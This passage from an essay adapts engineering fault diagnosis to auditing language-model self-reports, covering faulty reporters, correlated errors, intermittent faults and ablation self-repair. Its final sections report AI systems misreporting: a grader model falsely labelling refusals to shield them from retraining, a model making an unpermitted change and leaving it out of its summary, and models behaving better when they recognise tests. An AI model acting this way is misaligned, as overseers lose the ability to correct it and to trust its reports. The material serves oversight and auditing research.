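If one reporter may be faulty, an auditor might ask several and compare their answers. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1967), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, studied a similar problem in computers whose units test each other. In their model, a working unit always tests others correctly, while a faulty unit may report any result. Identifying up to t faulty units from the test results alone requires at least 2t + 1 units, each tested by at least t others. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) credits the proof of these two conditions to Hakimi and Amin in 1974.

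With only 2t units, the test results may not show which units are faulty. If the units form two halves of t each, and every unit reports that its own half is sound and the other half is faulty, the results are the same whichever half is faulty. Each unit also needs at least t testers. With fewer, all of its testers could be faulty, and no reliable result would show whether the unit is faulty too.

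The smallest useful case has three units in a ring, where A tests B, B tests C and C tests A. If at most one unit is faulty, the verdicts always identify it. A faulty unit could give any verdict, so its verdict is marked "either".

| A's verdict on B | B's verdict on C | C's verdict on A | Faulty unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Sound | None |
| Either | Sound | Faulty | A |
| Faulty | Either | Sound | B |
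| Sound | Faulty | Either | C |

Suppose C reports that A is faulty and B reports that C is working. If C were the faulty unit, B would be working and would have reported that C was faulty. So C is working, and its report on A is correct.

The guarantee does not hold with two faults, so two reporters that can fail for the same reason do not count as separate units. Suppose A is the bank's own reporter, B is an activation decoder made from a copy of the same network, and C is an unrelated model. If a defect in the shared weights makes A call B sound and B call C faulty, while C correctly calls A faulty, the verdicts match the last row of the table. The auditor would then discard C, the only sound reporter.

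*Hybrid Fault diagnosis capability analysis of Hypercubes under the PMC model* (2017) notes that in the mutual-testing model a fault-free tester can always detect the state of the unit it tests. Language models also violate this assumption, because a generally good reporter may still misjudge another one. Later versions of the theory allow fault-free units to make mistakes, but the simple guarantee no longer applies.

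#### Errors that models share

Majority voting has the same weakness. Suppose each reporter is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong on 10% of questions, and a majority of 15 on only 0.4%. Now suppose a shared cause makes all the reporters wrong on 15% of questions, and their other errors are independent. Each reporter is still wrong on 20% of questions, but a majority of three is now wrong on 16%. With 15 reporters the majority is wrong on 15%, and adding more cannot lower that rate.

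Tests of factual knowledge show such shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the majority vote did not always produce that answer. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because identifying that model requires an answer key, which an auditor of self-reports usually lacks.

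Models from different companies may still fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on several datasets and found that pairs of models agreed substantially even when both were wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, despite having no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so an auditor who chooses the best available reporters may end up with less independent ones.

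These studies tested models on questions about the world, and the results may differ for self-reports. Averaging several models' answers can cancel some errors, as it did in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, but not an error that all the models make in the same direction, such as the favourable bias in self-reports.

Before adding another reporter, the bank's auditor can ask the existing ones about decisions that paired tests have already settled. If two reporters are each wrong about 40 of 200 such decisions and their errors are independent, both should be wrong about the same decision roughly 8 times. If the auditor finds 30 such cases, the second reporter shares three quarters of the first one's errors, and its agreement with the first should be treated as weak evidence.

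## Do faults stay the same while they are being examined?

An engineer who combines several measurements of a circuit has to assume that the circuit did not change between them. De Kleer and Williams state two such assumptions for their General Diagnostic Engine, that measuring a device does not affect it and that a measured quantity keeps its value. They add that the second assumption rules out intermittent faults, because no component's behaviour may depend on the passage of time. Both assumptions can fail for a language model, because a question becomes part of the model's input and the same question can get a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

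### Does asking change the state?

To get a self-report, an auditor has to add a question to the prompt, and the network processes the whole question before it produces the first word of its answer. The question may therefore affect the fault being examined, whereas a voltmeter draws so little current that an engineer can usually ignore its effect on the circuit.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They used eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. After every reply, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. The original conversation therefore continued without any of the questions or ratings in it.

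They compared the ratings with probes for the same four states. To build the happiness probe, for example, they contrasted a model's activations under a system prompt that called for a happy tone with those under one that called for a sad tone. They read each probe over the reply before the question and again where the model began to answer. As a control, they also read it at the start of the model's next ordinary reply, which differs from the start of the answer only in the user's message before it.

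The rating question shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the control. Scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between the answer to the rating question and the next ordinary reply was only 0.12, so most of the usual carryover between replies had disappeared.

The ratings followed the state after the question more closely than the state before it. Even where ratings and probe scores were clearly and positively associated, the probe score from before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while the score from after it explained 13.6%. Over the ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the probe scores from before the question fell.

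The ratings still depended on something inside the model. When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating followed its own probe more closely than it followed the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32. Larger models' ratings did not track the state before the question any better.

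Asking about the length of the previous reply shifted the probe scores just as much, so the shift does not come from asking about feelings. All the questions had to be answered with a single digit, whereas the next ordinary reply was prose, so preparing to write a digit may account for part of the difference. Asking a question that could be answered in prose would help to show how much. The 13.6% figure may also be too high, because the probe reads the same computation that produces the rating and could be picking up the rating itself. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that they used only one wording for each state and compressed versions of all the models.

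For an auditor, the result matters most for questions about a model's present state. A later question cannot alter a decision that the bank's model has already made, or the activations behind it, because the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. The model could in principle use those activations when it answers, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that their models did so for the ratings. Unlike an engineer testing a broken device, the auditor can make copies of the conversation. The auditor can therefore avoid some of the disturbance by following Martorell and Bianchi's procedure of recording the activations first and then asking each question in a separate copy.

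### Faults that come and go

Repeating a failed run once is enough to check a component whose behaviour never varies, but if the fault is intermittent, a correct answer on the second run is little evidence about the first. De Kleer's *Diagnosing Multiple Persistent and Intermittent Faults* extended the original engine two decades later by giving each component a second number alongside its prior probability of being faulty. This number, g, is the probability that a faulty component works correctly on a given occasion. For example, a printer's roller might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being worn, and a worn roller might slip on 1 sheet in 100, so g would be 0.99.

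Suppose the bank's form once showed a false "yes" and nobody saved the raw answer behind it. Either the reporter or the form has an intermittent fault, both are equally likely, and the faulty part works 90% of the time. The auditor repeats the question and reads the raw answer each time. If the form is the faulty part, every raw answer should be correct. If the reporter is faulty, each has a 90% chance of being correct. After n correct raw answers in a row, the probability that the reporter is the faulty part is

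gⁿ / (gⁿ + 1), with g = 0.9.

Suppose the part that produces the raw answers is as likely to be faulty as not, and would still answer correctly 90% of the time if it were faulty. The probability that it is faulty falls to 26% after ten correct answers and below 1% after 44. A single wrong raw answer would show that it is faulty. If a faulty part would answer correctly 99% of the time, the auditor needs 458 correct answers to bring the probability below 1%. In de Kleer's tests on a circuit with 160 components, finding a persistent fault took 5.5 measurements on average, and finding an intermittent one took 94.

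The auditor may also need many runs to see the fault. If it appears in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 299 runs. Checking a repair takes about as many runs, since an unrepaired fault would have a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 runs. If the repair only halves the rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the auditor would need roughly 4,700 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Rare faults can still be serious. De Kleer, Kuhn and colleagues (2009), in *Continuously estimating persistent and intermittent failure probabilities*, give the example of a printer that leaves one page in 1,000 blank, which no customer would accept.

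These calculations need a value for g, which auditors rarely know in advance. Barinel, the program that combines spectra with hitting sets, estimates g from the runs.

#### Random faults and hidden causes

De Kleer distinguishes components that fail at random from those that only seem to. Two wires that touch by accident can make a sound logic gate look intermittent, because the engineer's diagram doesn't show the connection. *A New Bayesian Approach to Multiple Intermittent Fault Diagnosis* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, 2009) makes a similar point about software. A program may seem to treat identical inputs differently because it responds to details that the tester's description leaves out.

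Language models can have both kinds of fault. Sampling introduces randomness, and an unnoticed difference between two prompts can make a regular fault look random. In August 2026, for example, an assistant with an external memory told its developer that it had no memory of earlier conversations and was learning everything for the first time. The prompt for that answer contained excerpts from earlier conversations, including the fact the developer had just mentioned. Twenty hours later, the assistant brought up its stored memories in an unrequested message. The developer searched 88 calls whose prompts contained such memories and found no other denial.

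If every call had the same chance of a denial, one denial in 88 calls would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 6%. But the prompts differed, and the developer's message ended with a remark about not knowing whether the assistant already knew, which makes a stock denial more likely. The denial was also partly true, because the network itself keeps nothing between calls.

The developer had saved the full prompt, so replaying it a few hundred times could help separate these explanations. If the denial recurred in most replays, the fault would be a regular response to that prompt, but if it recurred in only a few, sampling would be a large part of the cause. Moving the memories elsewhere in the prompt would test whether the model had overlooked them, and relabeling them would test whether it had failed to treat them as its own memory.

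#### When there is no fixed rate

De Kleer's method still assumes that the chance of failure stays the same over time, that components fail independently and that measuring changes nothing. But a reporter's error rate may depend on the conversation, such as whether the user has objected to an earlier answer. A single average then depends on the mix of cases, as with the self-employed applicants, so the auditor should estimate a separate rate for each kind of conversation.

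It is hard to know which kinds of conversation matter, because almost any feature of a long prompt could affect an answer. *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults*, by Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu, extends diagnosis to failures that depend on a combination of components, but it deals with machines such as printers, which have a known list of parts to combine.

### Removing one part can change the others

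An engineer can test a suspect part by taking it out if the other parts keep working as before. In a language model, removing a part (ablation) often changes what the other parts do. They can make up for the loss, which makes an important part look unimportant. Researchers call this *self-repair*.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a model with 7 billion parameters compensates for a disabled layer as it completes factual statements. Using 1,209 statements, they disabled one attention layer at a time (attention layers move information between tokens) and measured the *logit* of the model's preferred next token, the raw score that determines its probability. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. A later attention layer raised the logit more than before, and some late layers that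 normally lower it did so less.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect in several model families when they disabled single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so disabling a helpful head improved the prediction. Possibly 30% of the repair came from a step at the end of the network that rescales the activations and amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

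#### Repair or a standing counterweight?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that when other parts of a system seem to make up for a part that has been removed, they are not repairing anything. Suppose one part adds 5 to an answer's score and a second part always subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds, so together they add 3. Removing the first part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The second part seems to have made up the missing 2, but it followed the same rule throughout.

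To test this, they gradually changed the strength of a signal in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that were judging whether statements were true. A backup that switched on after a loss should do nothing until the signal became weak enough. Instead, the contributions of 68 of the 81 later parts they examined changed in a nearly straight line as the signal went from full strength to its opposite. Of these 68 parts, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions well at strengths in between.

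The 81 parts were chosen for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small, an older model, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could affect followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

A study of undamaged models makes it more plausible that some parts of a model constantly offset others, even when nothing is broken. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers regularly cancel part of what the previous layer added, on nearly every token of ordinary text. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

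#### Does model size matter?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair in six models of the Pythia family, which share the same training data. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The researchers disabled the heads that retrieve the name, then accounted for the damage with the equation

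H = D − R − B − N.

D is what the disabled heads had contributed, and H is the harm that remains in the output. R is the relief from heads that normally suppress the answer, B is the net change in all other parts, and N is the effect of the final rescaling.

When ablation caused a loss of 0.5 logits, the rest of the smallest model (410 million parameters) restored about 0.55, slightly more than was lost. The rest of the largest model (12 billion parameters) restored only about 0.12, leaving a loss of about 0.38. Ablation was therefore much less misleading in the larger model. It is unclear whether this trend holds in today's far larger models or on other tasks, and McGrath and colleagues had found strong repair in a model with 7 billion parameters.

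Relief from suppression accounted for only part of the repair. With ten heads disabled in GPT-2 XL, the network restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from relief and 0.51 from the net change in other parts. This doesn't refute Ahmad and colleagues, because those other parts could include counterweights that Gupta and colleagues did not count as suppressors.

#### How an auditor can allow for it

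Suppose an engineer removes part of layer 20 from the bank's model, and almost all decisions stay the same. The part may still have been using postcodes, because later layers could have compensated for its loss. The engineer can compare the part's direct contribution to a decision with the effect of removing it, and a large gap would suggest compensation. The engineer can also hold the later parts at their original outputs during the removal, as Gupta and colleagues did with selected heads, or disable the likely substitutes. Holding parts fixed puts the network in a state it may never reach in normal use, so the engineer should check that both kinds of test point to the same part.

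### Reporters that respond to the test

Unlike a logic gate, a language model may answer differently depending on why it is being tested, because the prompt often reveals the purpose of a question or lets the model infer it.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that graded other models' work. Each transcript showed a model refusing an instruction on ethical grounds, and the grader had to label whether the model had complied, so the correct answer was always "no". In one version of the prompt, the grader read that developers would use a "no" to train future models out of such behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 then gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the prompt attached that consequence to a "yes" instead, the error rate on the same transcripts fell to 3.3%.

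The experiment tested reports about other models, and the researchers deliberately looked for failures by selecting refusals involving issues that Claude models often treat as morally important. Four models from other companies gave the wrong label in only 1 to 14% of calls. The result shows that a stated consequence can change a report, but it doesn't show how often this happens with self-reports.

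Part of the problem was that the question defined compliance too loosely, and some graders reasoned that a refusal could count as compliance with the developer's broader guidelines. With a stricter definition, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls, even when a "no" carried the unwelcome consequence. Under the original definition, giving it an option to decline reduced its wrong labels to 16.7%. An auditor should therefore define the terms of a question and allow the reporter to decline before concluding that the reporter is misreporting on purpose.

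A model's report can also mislead by leaving things out. In another simulation, a model made a change without permission, omitted it from its summary, and disclosed it only when asked specific questions about it. A summary that mentions no problem is therefore weaker evidence than a clear answer to a direct question, though that answer needs checking too.

#### What a clean test is worth

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. Suppose the bank's policy breaks its rule in 5% of ordinary cases, but recognises 80% of test cases as tests and follows the rule in all of those. It then breaks the rule in only 1% of test cases. The chance of finding no violations in 100 test cases is 37%, compared with 0.6% if the policy treated tests like any other case. If the policy recognised every test, no amount of testing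 would reveal the problem.

Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention being tested, but they warn that this can't rule out subtler forms of awareness. They estimated frequencies for the simulated tasks from 20 runs per model. Even if a model is unaware of being tested, 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

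Some tests remain useful even if the reporter or the policy adapts to them.

| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Send known answers through the interface | The interface changed them | It handles those answers correctly, since parsers and displays do not normally react to being tested |
| Compare reports with logs of ordinary use | The report or the log is wrong | The report was correct in those cases |
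| Repeat a question with a different stated use | The stated use affects the report | Little, since the model may infer the real use |
| Run a staged paired test | The policy broke its rule | Little, if the policy can recognise the test |

The bank's auditor can make the paired test more informative by starting from applications that the model has already decided in ordinary use. The model made those decisions before the audit, so only the reruns with a different postcode could reveal that it is being tested. If the model reaches the same decisions when rerun on the unchanged applications, then at least the rerun itself is not changing its decisions.

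To allow for adaptation when calculating probabilities, an auditor could add a failure mode to the system description in which the reporter answers correctly whenever it recognises a test. Correct answers in recognisable tests could never lower the probability of this mode relative to that of a sound reporter, because both predict the same answers. To tell them apart, the auditor needs reports that the model gave in ordinary use and a separate record of what it did.
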